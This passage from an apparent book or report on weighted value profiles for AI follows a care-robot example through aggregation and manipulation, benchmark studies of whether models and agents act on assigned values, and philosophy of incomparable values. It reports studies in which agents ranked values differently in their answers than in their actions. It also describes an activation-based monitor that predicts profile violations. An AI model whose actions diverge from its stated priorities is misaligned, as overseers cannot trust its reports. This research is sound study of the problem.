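They also draw on Sen's *liberalism* condition, which leaves some matters to the individual concerned. Sen proved that this can conflict with the Pareto principle, so no rule can guarantee both. Still, a clinic could let the patient alone decide what the daughter learns and combine profiles only for decisions about the nurse. Social choice theory can show what such an arrangement would rule out, but a person has to decide whether to accept those limits.

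### Exaggeration and manipulation

Stakeholders who know the rule may misreport their weights to get the outcome they want. Suppose the clinic's true safety weight is 0.80 instead of 0.70. The average is then 0.52, and the robot tells the nurse at once. If the patient claims a weight of 0.60 for autonomy instead of the true 0.50, and 0.10 for safety instead of 0.20, the average safety weight falls to 0.48 and the robot stays silent, as the patient wanted.

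The clinic can do the same. If everyone exaggerates as much as possible, the patient reports a safety weight of 0 and the other two report 1. The average is 0.67, and the robot tells the nurse. The average has then become a majority vote and no longer reflects how strongly people feel, which was the reason for averaging.

The median is much harder to manipulate here. With the original profiles, the median safety weight is the daughter's 0.55, and it stays there even if the patient reports 0 and the clinic reports 1. The midpoint is the easiest to manipulate. If the patient reports 0 instead of 0.20, the midpoint falls from 0.45 to 0.35. One dishonest person among 795 can move an average by at most about 0.001, but can move a midpoint by up to 0.5. A designer who chooses a high *p* to protect minorities therefore also gives dishonest stakeholders the most influence.

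Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more possible results, every voting rule except dictatorship sometimes rewards a voter for submitting a false ranking. Taking the median avoids this problem here only because the robot's choice depends on a single weight.

Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, considers such tactical voting only a small part of the danger. He divides manipulation by whether it targets who counts, how a system measures their values, or how it combines them. A designer can include only allies, ask loaded questions, or draw group boundaries to favour one side, as in gerrymandering. Outsiders can hack the system, spread propaganda or, in the worst case, kill people who hold other values. If a system follows the values of everyone now alive, such killing shifts its ethics towards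 the killers' values. Baum notes that past genocides of Indigenous peoples have already shifted society's aggregate values in this way, since these peoples tend to place more value on nature and future generations.

Baum's definition is deliberately broad and covers teaching ethics, which also changes people's values. Someone therefore has to distinguish good influence from bad. Baum argues that the standard for doing so cannot come from society's combined values, because those are what the manipulator has changed. He mostly has powerful future systems in mind and says few AI systems based on social choice exist today.

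For a care robot, the most realistic of his cases involves no lying. Several merging rules are ethically defensible, so a designer can try them all, pick the one that gives the preferred result, and then defend it on principle. A clinic that wanted to hear about every missed dose could choose *p* = 1 and call it utilitarian. The clinic could make this harder for itself by fixing the rule before anyone fills in a profile and recording the results the other rules would have given.

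## Whether AI systems act on the profile they are given

Geisslinger's planner always uses its weights, because they are part of the formula that ranks the car's possible paths. Anyone with the formula can calculate how changing the weight on average risk would change the ranking. The planner may still choose a bad path because a score or a weight is wrong.

A designer can give a language model a profile by putting it in the *prompt*, the text the model gets before it answers, or by training the model on responses that fit the profile. Neither method forces the model to multiply scores by weights. Its answer also depends on the rest of the prompt and on its earlier training, so it may correctly repeat the clinic's 0.70 weight for safety and then recommend silence, the option the clinic's weights rank last. Designers can find out how often this happens only by testing the model.

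A designer can reduce the risk that a model won't act on its profile by having the model score each option against each value, then using the profile's weights to calculate the choice. The model's habits still affect the scores, however, and the method doesn't work for open-ended tasks such as giving advice, which have no short list of options to score.

### Advice that fits one person's values

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tested whether a model's advice can reflect the values of the person asking. They started with 959 people from a nationally representative US sample who had completed the 57-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values, and picked 152 whose profiles differed as much as possible.

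A language model wrote 1,501 dilemmas, each with two values in conflict. In one, a person has won a funded six-month residency to document street vendors, but three older neighbours rely on this person for medicine deliveries, and a sister needs help with newborn twins.

Most dilemmas involve only some of the 19 values. A language model therefore gives each value a relevance of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the program multiplies this by the user's centred score, which is negative for values below the user's own average. Suppose the patient in the running example asks whether to tell their daughter about the refused dose. With invented numbers, the calculation might be:

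| Value | Patient's score | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent action | +1.0 | 1 | +1.0 |
| Personal security | +0.6 | 1 | +0.6 |
| Caring | +0.4 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| Following rules | −0.8 | 1 | −0.8 |

The program instructs the model to favour the two relevant values with the highest products, here independent action and personal security, and to play down up to two relevant values with negative scores, here following rules. It leaves out tradition, the patient's highest value, because tradition has no bearing on the question.

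The formula works less well for negative scores. If the patient scored −0.8 on two values, one fully relevant and one half relevant, the half-relevant value would get −0.4 and rank above the other. This affects the selection only when fewer than two relevant values have positive scores.

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then rated from 1 to 6 how strongly each response expressed each value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh calculated the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's own scores, counting only the relevant values. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

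| What the model received | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| The full profile | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| The two most relevant values | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| The same two values, with fine-tuning | 0.52 | 0.59 | not tested |

Fine-tuning used a small add-on to the model for each value, trained on pairs of responses in which only one expressed that value.

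Demographic facts made almost no difference, which is another reason not to build default profiles from them. The two-value prompt gave a better fit than the full profile in all three models. Poole and Jahanbakhsh credit this to the choice of relevant values together with the contrast between values to favour and values to play down. The contrast seems to account for most of the improvement, so a prompt apparently needs to include what the user would give up as well as what the user wants. When they removed the line about values to play down, in a test with half as many responses, Llama's correlation fell from 0.36 to about 0.30, roughly the level of the full profile.

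The fit also depended on which value came first in the profile. For people who put dominance first, Llama's correlation was 0.04 when given the full profile and 0.41 after fine-tuning. For people who put the preservation of nature first, the figures were 0.42 and 0.61. Correlations were also lower for people who put achievement or material resources first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that such values conflict with the caring, cautious tendencies that models acquire in training.

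A poor fit for dominance may be harmless, since a care robot should not serve that motive anyway, but a poor fit for achievement matters more. Without a profile, the model recommended that the writer of the residency dilemma stay at home, while the personalized versions recommended the residency for a user who put achievement and independence first. Either choice is reasonable, and a model that nearly always recommends staying gives poor advice to ambitious people.

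In a check with 51 participants, the two-value prompt raised their ratings of the targeted values only slightly, by 0.19 on the six-point scale (from about 4.4 to 4.6), and did not change their ratings of the other values. These participants did not rate the fine-tuned responses for values, so the 0.52 comes only from GPT-4o-mini, whose ratings correlated at 0.48 with people's.

Fine-tuning also lowered ratings of the responses' logic. A model judge gave the fine-tuned responses 3.4 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for responses without a profile. Human raters gave them 3.9, compared with 4.1.

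### Asking for a value at a set strength

Profiles specify how strongly someone holds each value, as well as how the values rank. Kim and colleagues, whose map of value frameworks an earlier section described, tested whether models respond to these differences in strength. For each of 32 values, they asked ten models to answer 500 prompts as a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects it.

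Grok-4, Gemma-3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 shifted a long way both toward and away from a value when prompted. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet shifted much less, particularly when the prompt asked them to reject benevolence or concern for all people. The shift also depended on the value. Hedonism rose when prompted but hardly fell, security started so high that it had little room to rise, and conformity barely changed. The step from "slightly" to "strongly" therefore varies in size by model and value, whereas a weight is supposed to set an exact exchange rate between values.

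Some of this resistance is welcome, because a model that won't reject benevolence is harder to misuse. But it also means that two clinics could load the same profile into different models and get robots that behave noticeably differently.

Mixtures of values were harder still. Kim and colleagues combined five values, asking the model to favour one strongly and two slightly, and to reject one slightly and one strongly. The strongly favoured value largely determined the response. Values the model was supposed to reject mostly just became weaker. A value it was supposed to favour slightly could even become weaker if it conflicted with the strongest one, as conformity did when universalism was strongest. If models treat numerical weights the same way, the patient's profile might work almost as if autonomy were its only dimension. This remains a guess, because Kim and colleagues used verbal degrees.

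In one study, model judges were unreliable at measuring values in a text. When several models rated the same texts from −10 to 10, they disagreed about whether the text supported or opposed the value for 48 percent of the texts. Disagreement fell to 29 percent when judges instead ranked each text among five reference texts of known strength and a program estimated its position from three such rounds.

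Poole and Jahanbakhsh relied on direct ratings by a single model. Random errors in those ratings would make the fit look worse than it is, but a bias shared by the rating model and the tested model could make it look better.

One of Kim and colleagues' tests avoids the problem because it needs no judge. They built value profiles for 22 demographic groups from a small part of a survey and had three models predict each group's most common answers to the remaining questions. The profiles raised average accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points, to between 56 and 59 percent. The gain is modest, and the test measured it for groups rather than individuals.

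### Models that judge other models' answers

Companies often train language models with a *reward model*, a program that scores responses so that training favours the better ones. If the reward model misreads a profile, the training will teach the wrong behaviour. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested six models in this role: two purpose-built reward models and four general language models acting as judges. Each model had to pick which of two responses a user would prefer. The test covered 288 users, created by combining 18 sets of answers to the World Values Survey with 16 sets of style preferences, such as long or short replies.

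Even the best model was right less than 75 percent of the time when given the user's full profile of about 200 statements about values. With only the relevant statements, accuracy rose above 99 percent. Part of that gap comes from the test's design, because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose correctly when given just the relevant information. The lower score is still worrying, since the full profile always included that information. A profile with three dimensions should cause less trouble of this kind, but one that also holds several stakeholders' weights, exceptions and vetoes could soon become long.

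The models also gave more weight to the user's style preferences than to the user's values. When the two favored different responses and the prompt didn't rank them, the models chose the response in the preferred style more often, by an average margin of 33 percentage points. The bias persisted when Ghate and colleagues shortened the profile to four style statements and four value statements. If a patient asked for privacy and brief messages, for example, the system might keep its messages brief but violate the patient's privacy by messaging the nurse.

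### From answers to actions

A care robot has to act, and a system that gives good advice may not act well. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models as *agents*, systems that carry out a task step by step with software tools. It built 394 simulated environments and 4,335 tasks, which cover 332 dimensions from 28 value frameworks.

Each task puts two values in conflict through circumstances such as a deadline or a shortage. The conflict is not stated in the instructions, so the agent reveals its priorities through its actions. For each task, the researchers prepared two reference courses of action, one for each value, and psychologists checked them. A language model then compared the agent's actions with both.

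The 14 models behaved fairly similarly. Among the moral foundations, care or loyalty ranked first for 11 of them. On a list of 14 everyday values, family loyalty ranked first or second for 10 models. Privacy ranked last or second to last for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, for which it was third from last. Independence never ranked above eighth.

If these tendencies carry over to care, a robot built on any of these models would start out biased against the patient in the running example, who gives autonomy and privacy 80 percent of the weight, and a clinic could not avoid the bias by changing supplier. However, the labels in that list may mean something different to the patient, and the tasks were not about refused medicines.

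Dong and colleagues also turned the tasks into multiple-choice questions for four of the models. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked authority first among the five moral foundations in its answers but last in its actions. GPT-5.4 ranked fairness fourth in its answers and first in its actions, while care fell from third to last. Only the questions stated the alternatives, so the models may have overlooked some conflicts while doing the tasks. The effect on a patient would be the same, and a clinic that tested its robot only by asking it questions would not discover the mismatch.

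An agent's behavior also depends on its *harness*, the program that gives the model its tools and standing instructions. The researchers ran three models in four harnesses: a basic loop, Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw. Changing the harness moved a model's score on a value by more than one point out of ten in 74 percent of the comparisons, and by more than two in 26 percent. The direction of the change was unpredictable. Codex made GPT-5.4 less closed-minded than the basic loop did, but made Kimi K2.5 more closed-minded. A designer therefore cannot measure a harness's effect on one model and apply the same correction to every other model.

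Dong and colleagues then tried to impose a new order on the five moral foundations, choosing for each model an order far from its usual one. They gave the order either in the prompt or as a *skill*, a set of instructions built into the harness. The ranks they report give these numbers of foundations, out of five, in exactly the right place:

| Model and harness | With a prompt | With a skill |
|---|---|---|
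| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, OpenClaw | 0 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5, Claude Code | 1 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5, Codex | 2 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5, OpenClaw | 1 | 3 |

Dong and colleagues give the skills' score as 3.7 out of 5, but that figure uses only the best harness for each model. Across all seven combinations of model and harness, the skills averaged 2.7. Prompts averaged 1.0, the score expected from a random order. However, the measure gives no credit for near misses, and prompts did move some values in the right direction.

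Steering mostly failed on Schwartz's ten values. With the skill in Codex, GPT-5.4 correctly moved stimulation from last to first and universalism from first to last, but it put the other eight in the wrong places. As in Kim and colleagues' mixtures, the extremes of the instruction had an effect and the finer gradations mostly did not. Kimi K2.5 was supposed to rank security last, but with the skill it ranked security first in two of three harnesses.

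GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are among the newest models in any of these experiments, and their makers have since released stronger ones. GPT-5.4's perfect result in Codex suggests that results from 8-billion-parameter models understate what newer models can do. But GPT-5.4 got only one foundation right with a skill in OpenClaw, so a more capable model won't necessarily follow its profile.

### Reading the priorities back

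A clinic could try to infer a system's weights from its behaviour instead of giving it a profile and hoping that it follows it. Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, proposes a way to do this for systems whose inner workings the user cannot see. He assumes that the system minimizes a weighted sum of losses. A tiny change from the best setting must then lower some weighted losses by as much as it raises others, which reveals the ratio between the weights.

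Suppose a robot alerts the nurse whenever its estimate of danger passes a threshold, and 100 of every 1,000 refused doses are really dangerous. Lowering the threshold slightly would catch 3 more dangerous refusals but cause 9 more false alarms. If the robot's threshold is the best one by its own standards, 3 missed dangers must be exactly as bad as 9 false alarms, so it treats a missed danger as three times as bad. Bontempi's general formula is:

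loss from a false alarm ÷ loss from a missed danger = slope × (share of dangerous cases ÷ share of harmless cases)

The slope is the rise in the rate of detected dangers divided by the rise in the rate of false alarms as the threshold falls. Here the rates rise by 3 in 100 and 9 in 900, so the slope is 3. The shares are 0.1 and 0.9, so the result is 3 × 0.1/0.9, or one-third.

Bontempi extends the method to continuous choices such as a car's speed. Driving faster raises the risk of an accident and lowers the risk of being late, so the chosen speed implies a relative weight for the two risks. He imagines a car that learned to drive in the Arizona desert and now drives in central Naples. An owner who accepts its driving style there implicitly puts less weight on human life than the designers did.

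The evidence so far comes from simple simulations. For 20 simulated yes-or-no systems, Bontempi knew the true ratios and could recover them. For the car, he compared ten speed rules on a 250-kilometre trip, and the method separated aggressive rules from careful ones. However, these rules had no known weights to check the result against. His printed formula for the car's weights also contains a mistake. It adds up the ratios from each time step instead of dividing one total by the other. If the ratio stayed constant over his four-step trip, the answer would be four times too large.

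A bigger difficulty is that the method assumes the system minimizes a weighted sum. In the running example, no weights could explain a robot that always waited an hour. Factual errors can also look like values under this method. If the robot underestimates how dangerous a missed dose is, it will behave as if it gave safety little weight.

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, look inside the model instead. While a language model processes a request, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. Che and Wu looked for patterns in these that predict which of two conflicting values the response will favour. In the simplest version, each value *i* has a fixed number *λ*ᵢ, and the program calculates a single number *z* from the activations for the request at hand. The *priority margin* between two values is

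*m*ᵢⱼ = (*λ*ᵢ − *λ*ⱼ) · *z*

A higher margin favours value *i*. Because each value has its own number, the program can predict the outcome of a conflict between two values even if it has no data on that pair. If it has learned how honesty and privacy each compare with other values, it can calculate the margin between them.

Che and Wu wrote 379 requests covering 16 pairs of values. In one request, the user wants to knock down a wasp nest without professional help, so a helpful answer may also be dangerous. The model received an instruction on which value to put first, and another model, Kimi K2.6, judged which value the response served better.

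Accuracy here is how often the program scores a response that breaks the instruction higher than one that follows it, and guessing would give 0.5. For pairs the program had not seen, accuracy averaged 0.69 to 0.81 across five open models. When trained on examples from the pair itself, the program reached 0.79 to 0.88 before the model had written a word. A program that read only the text of the request and instruction reached about 0.70. A monitor like this could warn a clinic that an answer was likely to break the profile in time to stop it.

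Che and Wu also changed behaviour by altering the activations. On eight pairs of values in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, this shifted the balance between the two values by an average of 43 points on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 3 points for random alterations.

The results were weakest for conflicts between two protective values, such as honesty and privacy. When the program had learned about privacy from only one other pair of values, it ranked honesty and fairness incorrectly relative to privacy. Adding more pairs helped with honesty and privacy. All five models are small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and no human judged the responses. A clinic could use the method on a commercial model only if the company gave the clinic access to the model's activations.

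Che and Wu excluded three pairs of values when they trained the program, including harm against privacy. In three of the five models, the value that the instruction put first was nearly enough to predict whether the response would break the instruction. This happens when a model usually favours the same value, whatever the instruction. For those models, either an instruction to put privacy before safety or an instruction to do the reverse would have had little effect.

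None of these experiments tested whether a language model, given a table of scores and a set of weights, picks the option with the highest total. A clinic could easily test this with the running example by giving the complete robot, including its harness, each of the three profiles and varying the wording and order of the options as Bond does. It would then count how often the robot keeps silent under the patient's profile and tells the nurse under the clinic's and the daughter's. The patient's profile would be the most revealing, because it ranks privacy and independence far higher than models usually do. The clinic would have to repeat the test after every update to the model or the harness.

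## Whether moral values can be weighed on one scale

A weighted sum lets a gain in safety offset a loss of privacy at a fixed rate. Many philosophers doubt that moral values work like that, so a profile could rest on a mistake even if a robot follows it perfectly. Their objections differ, and a designer can accommodate some more easily than others.

### No common unit, no comparison, and trumping

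Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, recommends calling values *incommensurable* only if they have no common unit of measurement. Without such a unit, nobody could say that the fairness of a tax is worth three times the pleasure of a slice of pie. The values could still be ranked, however. Chang's later *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* points out that giving a bonus to Oxfam may be morally better than buying a car with it, even if no unit measures how much better.

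Options are *incomparable* if even a ranking is impossible. Neither is better, and they are not equally good.

James Griffin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, says that one value *trumps* another if any amount of it, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other. In a weaker form of priority, which he calls *discontinuity*, enough of one value outranks any amount of the other. Chang illustrates the difference with the use of one's limbs and the pleasure of chocolate. If the limbs trump chocolate, no amount of chocolate is worth the use of a little finger. If there is only discontinuity, a huge amount of chocolate might be worth a little finger, but no amount would be worth a big toe.

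Trumping is the easiest case for a profile to represent, because a strict ranking expresses it directly. Discontinuity hardly needs a special rule when every scale stops at 1. With the clinic's weights, for example, a gain of 0.15 in safety outweighs the largest possible gain in privacy.

A profile with a single set of weights gives every option a total score. For any two options, either one scores higher or they score the same, so the profile cannot represent them as incomparable.

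The weights in a profile are exchange rates between values. If their author means them as measurements, the profile contradicts the claim that values have no common unit. Chang concludes that cost-benefit analysis, which needs such a unit, can be no more than a crude heuristic. But Aristotle, who denied that money measures all value, hinted that a stipulated currency might serve well enough for practical purposes. A clinic could defend its weight of 0.70 for safety in the same way, as long as it did not read much into small differences between totals.

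### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument that one option can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another relies on a small improvement to one of them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz applied it to a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. The decision theorist R. Duncan Luce published an earlier version in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, who later co-wrote the standard work on weighting objectives.

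Suppose the daughter has thought hard about the refused medicine and cannot call either silence (A) or telling the nurse at once (B) the better option. The patient then agrees to let the robot check their pulse in the evening if it stays silent. This raises the safety score of silence from 0.20 to 0.25 and changes nothing else. Call the improved option A+. The argument runs:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
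2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is still not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B.
5. So A and B are not equally good, and none of the three usual relations holds between them.

No single weight describes the daughter's view. With a safety weight of 0.5, A and B both score 0.60 but A+ scores 0.625, so a pulse check would settle the dilemma. Any other weight ranks one of A and B above the other from the start.

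### Incomparable, on a par, vague or unknown

Raz concludes that such options are incomparable. This is the most direct reading, since the argument rules out every relation people normally use to compare things.

Chang thinks that there is a fourth relation, being *on a par*. Her main argument, which Rabinowicz (2008) sets out in *Value Relations*, uses a chain of small steps. Applied to the robot, it starts with a terrible version of B, in which the robot tells the nurse, the neighbours and the patient's employer. This is clearly worse than silence, so the two are comparable. Each step then improves this version slightly in one respect, until only the nurse hears. Chang holds that such a small change cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. If so, B itself is comparable with silence, although it is neither better nor worse than silence, nor equally good.

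Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". The argument resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, although removing enough grains does.

John Broome and others attribute the original problem to vagueness too. "Better than", like "bald", has borderline cases, and the comparison of A and B may be one of them. This view is attractive because everyone already accepts that words are vague, so it needs no new relation in the theory of value. Broome also argued that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability, on the principle that the slightest asymmetry in favour of one thing makes it better, just as the slightest extra weight tips a pair of scales. Chang replies that this principle is plausible only for things that have a unit of measurement, and whether values have one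 is the point in dispute.

The remaining explanation is ignorance. One option may be better, or the two may be exactly equal, without the daughter knowing it. The best argument for this explanation is that she could fail to see a difference that exists, so she may not be entitled to the first step. This is convincing when she lacks facts, such as how dangerous the missed dose is, but less so when she knows the facts and is unsure only how much they matter.

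Boot, in *Problems of Incommensurability*, argues that even a large improvement to one option may not make it better than the other. In his example, a budget covers treatment for 500 of 1,000 patients. The 500 sickest would gain one quality-adjusted life year each, and the 500 who are less ill would gain two. Boot thinks that neither policy is better. He then doubles the benefit to the less ill to four years each and finds it plausible that treating them is still not better. If the original policies had been even roughly equal, such a large gain should have made treating the less ill the better policy. He concludes that helping the worst-off and doing the most good have no determinate relative weight.

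As further support, Boot cites a study by Erik Nord in which the weights that people implicitly gave to these two aims differed by a factor of 70. This spread is weak evidence that no right weight exists, because the method of questioning alone can change a person's weights considerably, as an earlier section showed, and some respondents may have been mistaken.

### When the same fact counts differently

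Jonathan Dancy objects to fixed weights, even where every case has a clear answer. According to his *holism about reasons*, a fact that favours an act in one situation may count for nothing, or against the act, in another. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an act, but a torturer's pleasure does not. Similarly, the fact that a message will reassure the daughter normally counts in the message's favour, but it may not count at all if she is reassured only because she likes to control her parent.

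Chang gives an example in which the importance of a value depends on the choice at hand. An emergency room doctor could save lives for 20 hours a day, but works 16 and spends some of the remaining time on good meals. She has not misjudged the value of life, even though a life matters more than a meal in almost any direct choice between them.

A related idea is the *organic unity*, a whole whose value differs from the sum of its parts' values. Chang argues that improving one part can therefore make the whole worse. For example, a murder-mystery epilogue might add a kind of literary merit to *Pride and Prejudice* but still spoil the novel.

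If she is right, even the most modest principle behind a weighted profile fails. Under this principle, which economists call *Strong Pareto*, an option is better overall if it is better on one dimension and at least as good on all the others. In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz defend it against three kinds of counterexample.

- **Imbalance:** Chang suggests that extra pleasure could make a life worse by unbalancing it. Hedden and Muñoz score one life 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning, and another 100 and 50. If imbalance is bad in itself, they say, balance is a third dimension. They set it at minus twice the gap between the other two, which gives 0 for the first life and −100 for the second. The second life is now worse on one dimension, so Strong Pareto no longer ranks it higher.
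- **Too much of a good thing:** A person can be too willing to take risks. The real dimension is then closeness to the right amount of boldness, and nobody can have too much of that.
- **Tiny improvements:** Two mildly insightful lines may seem too little to improve a whole novel. But if they make it more insightful and no worse in any other way, Hedden and Muñoz reply, they make it better, if only barely.

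Balance can also affect the total without being a separate dimension. If the total is the sum of the square roots of the scores, a life that scores 49 for both pleasure and meaning gets 14, while a life that scores 100 for one and 0 for the other gets 10. Raising either score still raises the total, but the same increase adds more when the score is low.

Hedden and Muñoz propose *Dimensionalism*, the view that how two things compare overall depends only on how they compare on the relevant dimensions. Context seems to threaten this view. If you have promised a friend to ignore modest price differences when you buy a coat, a slightly nicer coat may become the better choice, although neither coat has changed. Hedden and Muñoz answer that price is no longer a relevant dimension. Where context seems to change the weights instead, they recommend looking for deeper dimensions that explain the change,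 but admit that the search might fail.

These replies make an orderly theory of value possible, but a designer still has to find the right dimensions and notice when one of them stops being relevant. A practical response to Dancy is to limit each profile to a narrow class of situations, as the *applies_to* field does in the clinic's file. Strong Pareto is also far from enough to justify weights. It ranks A+ above A, but it doesn't rank A, B and C against one another, because each is better than each of the others on some dimension.

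Hedden and Muñoz also show that ignoring any dimension on which the options are incomparable is a dangerous shortcut. For example, three care plans might affect three people. Outcomes *x* and *y* are incomparable, and *x*+ is slightly better than *x* but still incomparable with *y*.

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | *y* | *x*+ | *x* |
| Daughter | *x* | *y* | *x*+ |
| Neighbour | *x*+ | *x* | *y* |

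Plan 1 is better than plan 2 for the neighbour, plan 2 is better than plan 3 for the patient, and plan 3 is better than plan 1 for the daughter. The other comparisons do not rank one plan above, below or equal to the other. A program that ignored these failed comparisons would have cyclic preferences, preferring plan 1 to plan 2, plan 2 to plan 3, and plan 3 to plan 1.

### A set of weightings instead of one

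Rabinowicz offers a way to use numerical weights without claiming that one weighting is correct. He analyses value in terms of the preferences a reasonable person may have. One option is better than another if every permissible preference ranks it higher. Two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. In *Value Relations*, Rabinowicz (2011) connects this analysis with weights. If several weightings of the dimensions are equally justified, each supports its own permissible preference.

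Suppose the daughter's admissible weights for safety run from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest divided between autonomy and privacy. As before, how the rest is divided makes no difference.

| Safety weight | A: tell no one | A+: tell no one, check pulse | B: notify at once | C: wait an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

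Waiting scores lower than both A and B at every admissible weight, so the robot can rule it out. A scores higher than B at one end of the range and lower at the other, so they are on a par. A+ scores higher than A at every admissible weight but still lower than B at 0.60. The table therefore reproduces the judgements in the small-improvement argument, which no single weight could do. It also fits Boot's larger improvements, because the safety score of silence would have to rise from 0.20 to about 0.47 before silence scored highest at every admissible weight.

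The program must compare options at the same weights. If it stored only each option's range of totals, it would have 0.52 to 0.68 for A and 0.55 to 0.70 for A+. These ranges overlap, so they don't show that A+ is better at every set of weights.

Rabinowicz proves that no choice of ranges would help if "better" means that one range lies entirely above the other. Let B+ be a slightly improved version of B that is still not better than A. The range for A+ must lie above that for A, and the range for B+ above that for B. If the top of A's range is at least as high as the top of B's, then A+ also lies entirely above B, which contradicts the third step of the argument. If B's top is higher, then B+ lies entirely above A, which contradicts the assumption that B+ is not better than A. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, likewise finds that no reasonable comparison of ranges allows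 for parity.

Rabinowicz calls two options "incomparable" only if nobody may prefer one to the other or be indifferent between them, and gives Sophie's choice of which of her children will live as a possible example. A set of weightings cannot represent this, because under each weighting either one option scores higher or the two tie. A designer who believes such cases exist has to list them separately.

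The limits of the range can also be challenged. The daughter may be no better able to defend 0.60 as the highest admissible weight than she was to defend 0.55 as the only one. But errors in the limits often do less harm. If the range were 0.45 to 0.55, A and B would still be on a par and waiting would still lose.

### Computing with incomplete weights

Preference programming, introduced earlier as a way to shorten interviews, is the method for such calculations. Salo and Hämäläinen (2004), in *Preference Programming*, describe it in three steps. The analyst turns a person's statements into limits on the weights, then looks for options that do at least as well as another under every weighting within those limits. If several options remain, the analyst asks for more information or applies a decision rule.

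Suppose the daughter says only that safety counts at least twice as much as autonomy and at least twice as much as privacy. Then safety has at least half of the total weight. Under every such weighting, telling the nurse at once is better than waiting and at least as good as silence, so the robot can act without knowing her exact weights.

Statements can also contradict each other. If the daughter adds that autonomy counts for more than safety, no set of weights fits all her statements. The analyst can then ask her to withdraw one, but Salo and Hämäläinen warn that this may undermine trust in the rest of her answers. Or the software can show her, before each question, which answers would be consistent with her earlier ones.

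Decision rules can disagree. If the admissible safety weights run from 0.35 to 0.65, waiting is back in contention, because it beats silence at one end of the range and telling the nurse at the other:

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total at the central weight, 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | A or B |
| Highest worst-case total | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.50 | C |
| Smallest possible shortfall from the best option | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.22 | C |

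Two of these rules choose waiting, even though it does not have the highest total under any single weighting. A method that picks the option most likely to have the highest total could therefore never choose it. Salo and Hämäläinen report simulations in which rules based on central values lost the least value on average, but this result depended on the assumptions. They advise groups to agree on a rule in advance, for the same reason that groups should agree in advance on how to merge profiles.

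Every rule in the table also removes the deadlock that the set of weights was meant to represent. With the original range of 0.4 to 0.6, all three rules leave A and B tied but choose A+ over B. The robot's choice is then settled by the pulse check, which did not settle the matter for the daughter. A record of the decision should therefore state that the rule decided it.

### What the robot should do in a deadlock

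The robot can ask someone, hand over the decision, or follow a rule the clinic declared in advance. Asking makes sense if the weights are merely incomplete. If they are complete and the options are on a par, more questions about the weights may only produce a number the daughter would not repeat tomorrow. It would be more useful to ask about facts, such as how dangerous it is to miss this dose.

In the running example, asking for guidance can also commit the robot to one of the options. If the robot asks the nurse what to do, it has already told the nurse. If it waits an hour for the daughter to reply and then notifies the nurse, it has carried out option C, which loses at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. The robot can consult the patient without either problem, but the clinic needs to settle other questions beforehand.

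Philosophers disagree about whether simply picking an option is justified. The economist Amartya Sen requires only that the chosen option be no worse than any other, which both A and B satisfy. Chang thinks a justified choice needs a positive comparison, so the robot may choose between options on a par but has no justification for choosing between incomparable ones. Boot finds it acceptable to pick between cheeses but not between serious moral claims. A judge with two valid claims before her cannot just toss a coin, because the losing party could rightly say that nothing outweighed their claim.

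Declaring a rule partly answers Boot's objection. For example, the clinic could decide that the patient's wish settles any deadlock about the patient's own treatment. The rule doesn't show that silence is better than telling the nurse, but it gives the daughter a reason for the outcome that doesn't depend on a programmer's taste.

The robot also has to stand by its choice. Suppose it promises silence in return for the pulse check (A+), then switches to telling the nurse (B), and before sending the message switches to silence without the check (A). Neither switch is to a worse option than the one before, but A is worse than A+. Broome's solution for people is that someone who has chosen law over music has also chosen law over a less successful career in music, and should keep to that unless they disown the earlier choice. A robot could likewise treat its first choice as binding until the facts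 or the profile change.

### Trade-offs people make and trade-offs they refuse

A designer may reply that people trade values against each other all the time. A clinic that employs one night nurse instead of two has accepted some danger to save money, even if it never put a price on safety. This is a good reason to write trade-offs down where others can criticize them. But making a trade-off doesn't justify it, since a burglar's choices also imply a rate of exchange between his gain and his victims' loss.

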